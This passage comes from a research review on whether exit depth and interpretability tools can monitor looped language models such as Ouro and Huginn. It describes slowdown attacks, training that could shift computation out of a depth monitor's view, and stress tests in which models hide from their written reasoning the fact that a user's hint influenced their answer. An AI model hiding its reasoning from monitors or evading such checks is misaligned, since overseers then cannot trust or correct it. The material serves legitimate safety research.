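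$$s = -\log P(d \mid c)$$

where $c$ might include the exit threshold, the position in the text and the kind of token the model is predicting. If the model normally runs all four loops on only 2% of the commas it predicts, a comma that gets four loops scores 3.9 nats.

The developer might want the alarm to catch errors, invented facts, or reasoning that affects the output without appearing in the text. These need not change the depth in the same direction. A model may run extra loops when it works out something it doesn't write down, but exit early when it confidently gives a false date.

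No published study appears to have tested whether the exit depth of a learned halting gate can detect errors or invented facts. The closest evidence comes from ordinary transformers, where researchers measure the layer at which a prediction settles. None of the studies below tests for concealed reasoning.

### Late predictions and correct answers

In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues applied the logit lens to every layer of several reasoning models. They defined a token as settled at the first layer whose prediction was close enough to the last layer's, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. They called a token "deep-thinking" if it settled only in about the last 15% of the layers. They sampled 25 responses to each question in four mathematics and science benchmarks, sorted the responses into five bins by their share of deep-thinking tokens, and correlated this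 share with accuracy across the bins.

The correlation between late-settling tokens and response quality averaged 0.687, compared with 0.605 for the best confidence measure and −0.594 for response length. It was positive in 30 of the 32 model-benchmark combinations. Responses with more late-settling tokens were usually better, so a monitor that treated unusual depth as a sign of error would have flagged the wrong ones.

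A correlation across five bins can be high even if the signal is nearly useless for judging a single response. For example, bins with accuracies of 50, 51, 52, 53 and 54% would give an almost perfect correlation. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning*, Meng, Xie and Chen (2026) report figures for both bins and single responses. For each token, they found the first layer at which the entropy of the logit lens prediction fell to 0.25 nats, checking every fourth layer, and averaged these depths over the response. With 16 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 17% in the group with the lowest average depth to 41% in the group with the highest.

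But the AUC was only about 0.6. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores of correct and wrong responses overlap so much that depth is a poor guide to whether any one response is right.

The relationship between errors and computation can also reverse. Wang and colleagues' halting head, at its low threshold, gave more loops to problems that the model had got wrong after one loop. A developer would have to find out for each model whether errors come with more computation or less.

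Detectors can do better by using the entropy at every layer instead of reducing it to one depth. *TriLens* (2026) trains a small network on three entropy values per layer to separate supported answers from invented ones. Of the methods compared, it had the highest AUC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and it beat an earlier detector, ICR Probe, by 12.1 points on average. Even a linear probe on the same values beat ICR Probe in all 12 combinations. A monitor for a looped model could use the entropy after each loop, with or without the gate.

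### The missing test in looped models

In the study of eight looped models mentioned earlier, *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro for six loops instead of its usual four. Its gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the top prediction had settled. They also graded mathematics problems on five levels of difficulty. The number of times the top prediction changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels.

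These models' predictions developed in almost the same way on harder problems as on easier ones. This is discouraging for error detection, because harder problems normally produce more errors. But the study did not compare correct and incorrect answers at the same level of difficulty, which a test of a detector would require.

A probe in *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) comes closer to a working detector. The model can process a token's state several times, and the probe reads 64 neurons to identify steps where the model should halt because another iteration would make a correct answer wrong. The probe flagged all 68 such steps and wrongly flagged 32 of 289 safe ones. The iteration count would have been a poor substitute, because 60 of the 68 steps came at the first iteration, but so did 212 of the 289 safe ones.

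### A normal pattern that moves

A monitor's baseline for normal depth can become outdated when the operator changes a setting. GPT-OSS-120B has three reasoning levels, which the operator selects in the system prompt. Chen and colleagues found that higher levels improved accuracy but lowered the share of deep-thinking tokens, even though the better responses within each level had a higher share. A monitor calibrated at the low level would therefore register a switch to the high level as a decline in quality.

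The correlation between depth and accuracy also depends on how depth is measured. For the same model on one mathematics benchmark, it was 0.869 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Further training can shift the whole pattern. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, the entropy of the base Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell below 2.5 nats by layer 10, while a version trained with reinforcement learning stayed above 5 nats until layers 15 to 20. Learned halting can shift too. Ouro's exits depend on the threshold, and AVERT's exits depend on the budget. Graves's networks used different numbers of steps when trained from different random seeds.

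The number format can also affect when a token exits. Ouro's exit arithmetic runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* discusses how this format affects halting. The largest number below 1 in bfloat16 is about 0.996, so an accumulated probability of 0.999 rounds to 1. A token could then exit early even at a threshold of 1, a setting that should send every token to the last loop.

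If a monitor stores the gate's probabilities after each loop, its signal no longer depends on the halting threshold. It still needs recalibrating whenever the model, the budget, the reasoning level or the serving software changes. The calibration data should come from text the model generates under the same conditions. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* reports that hiding the keys and values that stopped tokens would not have computed in real generation reversed one model's lead over its baseline.

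A calibrated threshold may still miss its target on new questions of the same kind. Under the stricter rule in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, the measured loss on the test questions stayed within one point for all nine combinations of benchmark and stopping rule, but for four of them, the upper estimate of the loss was above one point.

Recalibrating the false-alarm rate is fairly easy because it requires only ordinary traffic in which the events of interest are rare. Recalibrating the hit rate requires labelled examples of those events, and for concealed reasoning, nobody has a large collection of confirmed cases from deployed models.

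### Inputs that change the depth

Someone who controls the input can also change how much computation a model uses. The first systematic study, *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), tested image classifiers that stop at an intermediate layer once they are confident enough. It used a score called efficacy to measure how well a model uses its early exits. Efficacy is close to 1 if most inputs exit very early and 0 if none do. The study's attack, DeepSloth, changed images in ways people would not notice and reduced efficacy by 90 to 100%. In a setup that split the model between a small device and a server, the attack made responses take 1.5 to 5 times as long. A single change applied to every image reduced efficacy by 5 to 45%.

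*BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (Coalson, Ritter and colleagues, 2023) did the same for text classifiers with WAFFLE, an attack that replaces words in a sentence. WAFFLE reduced efficacy from 0.35 to 0.09 for one exit method on a paraphrase task, and from 0.28 to 0.05 for another on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Methods that saved more computation were more vulnerable.

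An attacker could use such inputs to bury a monitor in false alarms. A more serious problem is that an attack can make a model wrong without making it compute longer. Hong and colleagues also tested existing attacks that were designed only to cause errors. One of them produced these results:

| Image classifier | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Efficacy before | Efficacy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
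| VGG-16 | 89% | 10% | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-56 | 87% | 1% | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MobileNet | 87% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.93 |

Under the attack, the models got nearly everything wrong and exited earlier than before, so a monitor that flagged unusually long computation would have missed it.

Training on attacked examples gave little protection in either study. Coalson and colleagues had more success asking a conversational model such as ChatGPT to clean up the text before classification. An operator could also run both the original and the cleaned text and compare their depths. This would take roughly twice the computation, and any rewording will change some depths even when there was no attack.

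These attacks targeted classifiers, and most of the exit rules relied on confidence. No one appears to have published a similar attack on a generative looped model with a learned gate. Ouro's limit of four loops would restrict the extra computation, since most tokens already run two or three at common thresholds. But an input that sent every token to the fourth loop would make the exit depths uninformative.

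### Training that changes what depth means

If a developer rewards a model for short or ordinary-looking depths, training could remove unnecessary computation, which would do no harm. It could also keep the computation but move it to where the monitor would not flag it, for example by having the model do more within its first loop, spread the work over earlier tokens, or write more intermediate text. Training could also change only the gate, as in the second stage of Ouro's training.

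No published study appears to have tested this argument by training a looped model against a depth monitor and checking what its depths still revealed. Some results make it plausible. *LoopRPT* used reinforcement learning to make Ouro exit earlier, which reduced the time per token by 39.5% on the larger model with a context of 4,096 tokens. This shows that training can move exits a long way, but not whether the remaining differences in depth between tokens still reflect the work involved. In Graves's networks that learned to "cheat", pressure to save steps was enough to make the expected depth differ from the actual depth.

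Chen and colleagues suggest that at higher reasoning levels, GPT-OSS shifts computation from the layers of each token to generating a longer text. The share of deep-thinking tokens falls at these levels, but part of that fall may come from dividing by a larger number of tokens.

Developers should keep the monitor's score out of the training objective. They should also avoid using it to choose between model versions, because repeated selection applies the same pressure more weakly. As a further check, they can run every loop on a sample of tokens and compare the loop at which the gate exits with the loop at which the prediction stops changing. If the gap grows from one version to the next, the gate has drifted away from the computation. This check would catch changes to the gate alone, but it could miss changes if joint training moves both the gate and the predictions, as Popescu and colleagues'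 results on trajectories suggest it could.

### Fifty thousand alarms

The tokens a monitor is looking for are also rare, so false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. For example, if 100 of a million tokens matter, a detector that flags 60% of those and 5% of the others would flag 60 tokens that matter and about 50,000 that don't.

| | Tokens | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that matter | 100 | 60 |
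| Other tokens | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,055 |

About one alarm in 834 is correct. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.006% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same hit rate.

If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the hit and false-alarm rates of the detector in this example correspond to an AUC of about 0.91, which is comparable to the best detectors of invented facts that read hidden states directly. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), two simple kinds of probe reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94 on three datasets at the best layer. Such figures can depend heavily on the test. In *PARALLAX* (2026), the same kind of detector on the same layer reached 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.71 on another.

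A token-level signal with an AUC of 0.6, the value Meng and colleagues found for whole responses, would do far worse. Under the same assumption, it would catch about 10% of the tokens that matter at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator would get 50,000 alarms, of which about ten would be correct.

Pooling the scores over a whole response could help if the important tokens are concentrated in a few responses. Suppose the million tokens form 1,000 responses of equal length. An ordinary response then has about 50 false alarms, give or take seven. If the 100 important tokens are spread over 100 responses, each adds only about half an alarm to its response, too little to notice. But if two responses contain 50 important tokens each, those responses have about 77 alarms on average. A rule that flags responses with more than 70 alarms would catch each of them about four times in five. It would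 also flag about two of the 998 others, so a person could easily read every flagged response.

This calculation assumes that false alarms at different tokens are independent. In Ouro, most tokens exit at the same depth as the previous token, so false alarms would probably come in runs. If they came in runs of ten, more than a hundred ordinary responses would have as many alarms as the two responses that matter.

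A monitor's accuracy also depends on how it combines token scores into one score for the response. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies detectors that do this. Max-pooling takes the highest token score, so it can detect a single invented fact in a long answer, but it needs a finely graded score. Exit depth in Ouro has only four values, and nearly every long response will contain a token that reached the fourth loop, so max-pooling would give nearly all long responses the same score.

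One answer can have a smaller share of deep-thinking tokens than another but a larger number of them. Chen and colleagues print two GPT-OSS answers to one geometry problem. The correct answer has 3,725 tokens, of which 19.0%, or about 710, are deep-thinking tokens. The wrong answer has 27,724 tokens, of which 13.9%, or about 3,850, are deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many as in the correct answer.

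### Choosing where to look

Per-token computation is more useful when a mistake does little harm. Chen and colleagues used their measure to choose among 48 responses to the same question. They computed the share of deep-thinking tokens in the first 50 tokens of each response, finished only the top half, and took a majority vote. The vote can still succeed if the measure rejects some good responses. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-120B at its medium level scored 94.7% this way and 92.7% with a vote among all 48, which took about twice as many tokens. Selecting responses by confidence scored 87.3% on AIME 2025, but did slightly better than selecting by deep-thinking share on a science benchmark.

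An operator could similarly use depth to select tokens for a test that takes more computation. In the invented example, the first detector narrows a million tokens to about 50,000, including 60 of the 100 important ones. Suppose a second test flags 90% of the important tokens and 1% of the others, and its errors are independent of the first detector's. Running it on the selected tokens would produce 54 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one in ten would be right. Running it on all million tokens would find 90 of the 100 important ones but produce about 10,000 false alarms.

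Using exit depth to choose which tokens get a second test saves effort only if that test is slow or needs a lot of compute. A linear probe can run on every token with little compute, so there is little reason to select tokens for it by exit depth. Activation patching requires running the model again for each change, and human review is slower still. For these two methods, even a weak ranking of tokens by exit depth can help, provided it works better than ranking them by entropy.

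The hard tokens were important in Yu and colleagues' experiment with Huginn, which supports choosing tokens by how their predictions develop. But finding those tokens required the predictions from every loop, which a log of exit depths would not contain.

An operator can also use depth logs to find requests that consume unusually many loops, including slowdown attacks, and to notice when a gate has collapsed onto one depth after further training. Neither use requires any inference about errors or intentions. The log directly records the computation the operator wants to measure, provided the software stops computing when the gate halts.

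## Does variable depth hide computation from tools built for fixed layers?

To use probes, the logit lens or activation patching, a researcher must specify which state to read or change. In an ordinary transformer, the token and layer number are enough because each layer processes each token once. The smaller Ouro model runs the same 24 layers up to four times, for a total of 96 layer passes, so "layer 12" can refer to any of four states. A token that exits after the second loop goes through only 48 of those passes.

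### Layer 12, four times over

A complete address consists of the token, the loop and the layer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, combine the loop and layer into one number, the virtual layer. For the smaller Ouro, counting from one, layer $\ell$ in loop $r$ is pass

$$v = 24(r-1) + \ell$$

so layer 12 runs as passes 12, 36, 60 and 84.

Software that records hidden states usually attaches to each layer a small function, called a hook, that stores the state whenever the layer runs. If the hook stores states under the layer number alone, each loop's state overwrites the previous one. Wang and Reid point out that a standard recorder keeps only the last loop's state and gives no error. Their own software gives every pass a separate hook.

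Early exit makes the overwriting more misleading. Ouro's released code runs all four loops even when the prediction comes from the second. The recorder would therefore keep pass 84, although the prediction depended on passes 12 and 36. A researcher probing the recorded state would be studying computation that the prediction did not use.

If the software really stopped when a token exits, the recorder would keep pass 36 for this token and pass 84 for a token that ran every loop. A probe trained on this mixture could learn to tell loops apart. If hard tokens tend to exit later, the probe might appear to detect a representation of difficulty.

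Skipped blocks cause less trouble for tools built for fixed layers. In a mixture-of-depths model, block 9 always comes after block 8 and runs at most once for each token. A token that skips block 9 has the same state before and after it, which is directly visible in the record.

Some models still change the state at a skipped layer. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) describe *vSkipper*, a system for serving such models, and test it on FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that skips eight of its 32 layers on average. At a skipped layer, FlexiDepth drops the attention result and runs a small adapter in place of the MLP. Under vSkipper, the layer also computes and stores the token's keys and values, so the cache is complete for later tokens, unlike in a mixture-of-depths model.

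vSkipper also uses skipping only when it expects to save time. On one type of GPU, it starts skipping layers during generation once the server holds about 200,000 tokens in its caches, and below that level new requests normally run every layer. The same text could therefore use all 32 layers on a quiet server and fewer on a busy one. Anyone who wants to reproduce a recorded state needs to know which mode the server was in.

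### What remains after a token exits

In Ouro's released code, the loops after a token's exit still produce keys and values that later tokens read. The exit depth therefore limits only the computation behind the token's own prediction. Computation after the exit can still influence later text, and an observer who stopped recording at the exit would miss it.

Ragged KV, the cache rule that Mishra and colleagues propose, removes the extra passes. If an earlier token $i$ exited after loop $e_i$, a later token in loop $d$ reads that token's entries from loop

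$$b_i = \min(d, e_i)$$

In the invented example "The capital of Australia is", the states at "capital" and "Australia" exited after one loop, the state at "of" after two, and the state at "is" after four. The next table shows which loop's entries the state at "is" reads.

| Current loop at "is" | Entry for "capital" | Entry for "of" | Entry for "Australia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loop 1 | Loop 1 | Loop 1 |
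| 2 | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 1 |
| 3 | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 1 |
| 4 | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 1 |

These four tokens run eight loops in total instead of 16. To avoid storing copies, the software uses a table that maps each requested entry to a location in memory. A tool that requests the loop-three entry for "of" therefore receives the loop-two entry. The substitution isn't visible in the data, so the tool also has to record the exit depth.

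The cache rule also changes what a patching experiment measures. Under Ragged KV, replacing the loop-one entries for "capital" directly changes what "is" reads in all four loops, whereas under Ouro's released code it directly changes only what "is" reads in the first loop. The patch could have a larger effect under Ragged KV simply because the model reads the entries more often.

Ragged KV also changes the states themselves, because attention reads different entries. The effect on scores is small. Across four benchmarks with written answers, the smaller Ouro model averaged 64.2% with four loops for every token and 62.9% with Ragged KV at an average of 3.05 loops. A fixed three loops gave 60.5%. Even with similar scores, a probe trained on states from one cache rule may still fail on states from the other.

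ANIRA keeps an exited token's state fixed while other tokens continue. A logit lens applied to that token in later loops would show the same prediction each time. This would look like a computation that had settled, although no computation took place for that token in those loops.

### Tools that fail between loops

Looping makes the logit lens more reliable at the end of each loop. Ouro's training applied the output layer there, so the lens gives the prediction the model would have made if it had stopped. Wang and Reid measured how far the lens's predictions were from the model's final prediction in the larger Ouro model. The divergence was 1.7 nats after loop one, 0.5 after loop two and 0.1 after loop three, but it was 0.8 nats one layer before the end of loop four.

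A state 47 passes earlier thus gave a better reading than the one right before the end. The rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is more likely to occur because the output layer doesn't fit states in the middle of a loop than because the model's prediction changed. Someone who plotted the lens over all 192 passes might interpret it as a change in prediction.

For those states, Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in a state $h_v$ would affect a later state $h_t$, averaged over 1,000 texts:

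$$J_v = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_v}\right]$$

Multiplying a state by $J_v$ maps it to a later target point, and the output layer then decodes the result. With the last pass of Ouro as the target, the lens showed only punctuation in the first three loops. It showed meaningful content from loop two onwards when each loop had a separate target at its end.

They followed one concept, Italy, in detail, using the text "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". The word "Italy" doesn't appear in the text, but the model needs the concept to answer.

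| Where the lens carried the state | Layer passes crossed | Similarity to the real later state | Was "Italy" still readable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Within one Ouro loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| From Ouro's loop two to loop three | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Distance alone doesn't explain the failure, because the state as a whole was better preserved in Ouro than in Qwen. Wang and Reid conclude that each loop converts its content into a form the output layer can read, and that the next loop converts it back in a way no linear map can capture. The table covers only one riddle, but the punctuation readings suggest that the problem is more general.

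In Huginn, by contrast, the lens worked across about two loops. Lenses fitted separately for different loops were almost identical when they covered the same distance, so a researcher could fit one and reuse it throughout. According to Olszowiec and colleagues, Blayney and colleagues had earlier found that each layer in Huginn's block converges towards its own fixed state, but that Ouro's layers do not. So in Huginn's late loops, a layer number once again nearly identifies a single state.

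Probes may also need retraining for each loop. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an answer will be correct. In one test, the scores of probes trained on the first loop fell by 0.11 to 0.21, which the paper presents only as an initial sign that the first loop stores the information differently. A fine-tuned language model could predict correctness about as well from the text alone, so much of what the probes detected was also available in the text.

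### Edits that wear off

Researchers who patch a fixed stack of layers usually change a state once and measure the effect on the output. In Ouro, Wang and Reid found that they could insert or remove a concept only by repeating the edit in every remaining loop, because each loop tended to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, edits worked only within about two loops of the point where the researchers measured their effect. A single early edit in either model might therefore have no effect on the answer even if the model uses the concept.

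The choice of what to remove also matters. In one of their experiments, removing one direction from the state had no effect, but removing ten did. Sesodia and colleagues had more success with one edit in their ring task, possibly because they copied an entire state instead of changing one concept.

How the prompt enters the loop may explain some of these differences. In Ouro, the prompt supplies the starting state, and later loops receive only what the previous loop passed on. Huginn and two other models in the study by Olszowiec and colleagues receive the prompt again in every loop. The researchers added random noise to the starting state at the last prompt token. Noise four times as large as the state made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text, while noise 50 times as large left the other three models largely unaffected. A failed edit to Huginn's starting state is therefore weak evidence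 about what the later loops use.

Attention heads, the parallel units of an attention operation, were easier to follow. Olszowiec and colleagues used eight statistics to describe where each head attended, then compared how much a head changed between loops with the typical difference between heads. A ratio of 0 would mean that the head's role stayed fixed, and a ratio of 1 that it could not be told apart from other heads. The ratios ranged from 0.02 to 0.44 across the eight models, so a description of a head in one loop probably still applies in the next. But the study covered only the last layer of each block.

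A head can keep its role and still become much more active. In prompts that contained the answer to a question, the smaller Ouro model's attention to the answer rose 16-fold within two loops. In the first loop, no model's attention to the answer was above chance. A map of the layers made from that loop alone would not have shown the retrieval.

### A variable that the output layer ignores

Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, identify something that the logit lens cannot show at any loop. Most language models normalise a state before the output layer reads it. With the common method RMSNorm, they divide the state by its root mean square, so multiplying the whole state by a positive number $\alpha$ makes practically no difference:

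$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\alpha H) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(H)$$

The states (3, 4) and (300, 400) give identical predictions. The token loss therefore provides no direct reason to keep the state small, even if training applies it after every loop. Meanwhile, the loop adds its update to the unnormalised state:

$$H_{k+1} = H_k + B(\mathrm{Norm}(H_k))$$

The update $B$ depends on the state's direction but not on its size. A perpendicular update of length 1 turns a state of length 10 by 5.7 degrees, but a state of length 1,000 by only 0.06 degrees. Two states with the same logit lens reading can therefore respond very differently to the next loop.

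Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 and 129 million parameters, with no normalisation between loops. The table gives results for the 129-million-parameter models, all trained on the loss after each of four loops. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss, so lower is better.

| Training | Average length of the final state | Perplexity after one loop | Perplexity after four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
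| Normalised output | 56,051 | 4.98 | 4.97 |
| Output without normalisation | 77 | 4.68 | 4.55 |
| Normalised output, penalty on size | 22 | 4.67 | 4.53 |

The states in the first row grew so large that further loops hardly changed their direction, so a confidence rule stopped every sequence after one loop. The model had lost the ability to benefit from more computation, but a depth log would have made it seem efficient.

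The hidden variable, the state's length, did not seem to hold much useful information. When Sharma and Vu rescaled each state to the length it had after the first loop, the loss rose by at most 0.0055 nats. Ouro also normalises its states between loops, which should prevent their length from growing. However, its output layer does ignore length, since multiplying the smaller model's final state by factors from 0.1 to 10 left the loss practically unchanged.

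Changes in a state's length can still mislead an observer who measures how far the state moves. In Lam-Muir's model, the state moved about twice as far per loop after the correct answer appeared as before, but its direction changed only 6% as much. About 96% of the squared movement after the answer appeared was change in length, which had almost no effect on the prediction. Lam-Muir had originally interpreted the raw distances as evidence about when the computation settled, and withdrew that claim after checking the directions. Recording length and direction separately avoids this mistake, but Sharma and Vu leave open whether other variables can also change with little effect on the model's output.

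### Hidden steps that can be decoded

Reasoning outside the text may still be readable. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies Coconut and CODI, two methods in which a model feeds its final state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. Each of these latent steps has its own position in the sequence, so layer numbers remain unambiguous. The models took six latent steps before answering.

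The models almost always gave the same answers on two sets of logic problems without any latent steps. They needed at least some latent steps for arithmetic, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the reasoning in those problems. They applied the output layer to each latent step, kept the ten most likely tokens, and searched backwards from the answer for the numbers in a known solution.

One problem was to find the total time someone spent on three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The intermediate results 30 and 40 appeared in the latent steps, followed by the answer, 70. Depending on the model, the search found a complete solution for 65 to 93% of correctly answered problems.

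The result is encouraging for monitoring, but it may not transfer to looped models. Coconut and CODI are trained on written solutions, and Coconut's training replaces the written steps with latent ones a few at a time. This training may keep each latent step close to something a person would write. Ouro's loops are not trained this way, and researchers who used similar decoding on Huginn found little stepwise reasoning.

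Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that doesn't require a known solution. The method takes a candidate calculation for a latent step, changes the prompt, and checks whether the decoded numbers change as that calculation predicts. It found a verified line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, where a monitor would need it most.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) argues that researchers should require controls and causal tests before they treat a pattern in latent states as an explanation. Otherwise they might monitor the wrong features and miss the computation behind harmful behaviour. The punctuation readings in Ouro could easily have led to this mistake. Without the second set of lenses, they would have suggested that the first three loops contained nothing of interest.

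### How much reasoning can stay unwritten?

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers check this text for unwanted behaviour. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains why the text is informative, using a measure called opaque serial depth. This is the length of the longest sequence of computation steps that must happen one after another without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written token.

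In an ordinary transformer, information can move between tokens through attention, but it always moves up the stack. After the last layer, it has to become a token before it can return to the first layer, so a 24-layer model can run at most 24 layers in sequence without writing a token. Looping through those layers four times raises the limit to 96, and exiting after the second loop lowers it to 48 for that prediction. But opaque serial depth measures the longest such sequence the system permits, so it doesn't fall just because most tokens exit early.

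*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as interpretable only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output there during pretraining. Developers also must not have added new kinds of output at that step, such as continuous states, or changed the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. By this standard, the predictions after Ouro's first three loops would not interrupt an opaque path, because the next loop receives the whole state and not just a token.

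That choice can change the result a lot. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates the measure for a model that revises its text over several steps. The upper bound is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate results count as opaque, but 1.1 times if they count as interpretable.

The cache rule can affect the length of an opaque path even more than the number of loops does. To save memory, Zhu and colleagues considered keeping only the last loop's keys and values for generated tokens. Mishra and colleagues report that this reduces performance to zero on many benchmarks. This rule would also remove the limit of 96 passes. In its first loop, a new token could read the previous token's fourth-loop result, then pass its own fourth-loop result to the next token. Each token would extend the path by three loops, or 72 layer passes in the smaller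 Ouro model. After 1,000 tokens, the path could be about 72,000 passes long.

Ragged KV doesn't have this effect, because a token never reads an entry from a deeper loop than its own. Two systems with the same weights and exit depths can therefore allow very different amounts of unwritten reasoning.

### Do more loops make the written reasoning less informative?

A higher limit doesn't show that models move their reasoning out of the text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether they do, using eight tasks whose prompts contained a decisive piece of information. In five of the tasks, this information was the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. A second language model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the information had influenced the answer.

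The score takes into account that a model may solve some problems without help. If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the success rates without and with the information, at least a share

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the successes must depend on it. The score is the share of successes that the monitor flags, divided by $R$ and capped at 1. With success rates of 40% and 80%, $R$ is one half. If the monitor flags 30% of the successes, the score is 0.6.

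Wang and colleagues ran Ouro's reasoning versions with four, six and eight loops. The clearest changes came in stress tests, where the prompt asked the model to conceal the influence. In one of these tests, the smaller model's scores changed as follows:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. Changes in the score did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy or reasoning length. At greater depths, the model more often presented the user's guess as a check on its own work or left it out.

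These results fit the concern that extra loops let a model do more without writing it down, but they don't establish it. Ouro was trained with four loops, so six and eight are outside its normal range. Olszowiec and colleagues found that running the smaller base model for six loops lowered its next-token accuracy from 60.5% to 58.0%. The extra loops may have changed how the model wrote, or how it followed the instruction to conceal something, without adding useful hidden reasoning. Comparing two, three and four loops would have avoided this problem, but Wang and colleagues excluded two loops because the model repeated itself too often.

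They also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six models that don't loop. Each of the six was similar to it in parameter count, layer count or total layer passes. With ordinary prompts, Nanbeige averaged 81.4%, and the others ranged from 67.2% to 76.9%. In one stress test it averaged 78.8%, within the others' range of 66.2% to 79.3%. It was not substantially less monitorable than the other models.

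The models differ in their training data and abilities, which could hide an effect of looping. Nanbeige makes 44 layer passes, no more than an ordinary transformer might, so opaque serial depth gives little reason to expect a difference. Wang and colleagues cite a September 2026 post by Kuhn and colleagues, which reports that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable in one setting.

Neither comparison tests variable depth. Nanbeige's loop count is fixed, and the software that ran Ouro did not support its halting gate, so every token went through every loop.

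### Complete records and movable limits

The best argument that variable depth hides nothing is that anyone who runs the model can record every state. In the smaller Ouro model, storing all 96 states of 2,048 numbers for one token takes about 0.4 megabytes in a 16-bit format, or 400 megabytes for 1,000 tokens. Storing only the states from the ends of the loops takes about 16 megabytes for 1,000 tokens. An ordinary 96-layer model of the same width would produce as much data and have four times as many separate layers to analyse. If a token really stops after loop two, it has no later states to record.

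As long as the limit on depth stays in place, Ouro can't carry out a calculation that needs thousands of sequential layers without writing intermediate tokens. Sheffield and colleagues find that opaque serial depth in open-weight models has grown slowly and mostly follows the number of layers. It would probably keep growing slowly if developers only scaled up ordinary transformers.

The opposing case is that variable depth can mislead these tools even when no state is missing. A recorder can save the state from the wrong loop, Ragged KV can return an entry from an earlier loop than the tool requested, and a lens can show punctuation where the model represents a country. All three errors produce plausible data without a warning. Researchers found them because they knew the architecture and had another measurement to compare with. An outside auditor who receives states labelled only by layer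 number would lack both that knowledge and a second measurement.

Limits on depth can change without retraining. Huginn has four layers in its loop and four outside it, so 16 loops give 68 layer passes and 256 loops give 1,028, though 256 loops brought no further gain in Lu and colleagues' test. New designs could bring larger changes. Sheffield and colleagues single out full-bandwidth transformers, which carry an opaque state from token to token through the entire text, much as Ouro would with the last-loop cache.

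Low depth doesn't guarantee readable reasoning either. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist saying that the computation depth of its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Wang and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found Astra's chain of thought substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. If both statements are correct, monitorability can fall substantially while depth at most doubles. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend tracking depth alongside direct tests of monitorability.

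The documented errors support the sceptics' doubts about the reliability of existing tools, but not the claim that the computation is inaccessible. Correct addresses and a record of the cache rule would fix the first two errors, and using a separate lens for each loop fixed the third. It is still unknown whether these tools work when neighbouring tokens exit at different depths. Olszowiec and colleagues ran every loop without early stopping, and Wang and Reid used fixed numbers of loops. A direct test would be to train probes on Ouro's states at full depth, then apply them to the same texts under Ragged KV at several exit thresholds. If accuracy fell mainly at tokens that follow early exits, the missing cache entries would probably be the cause.
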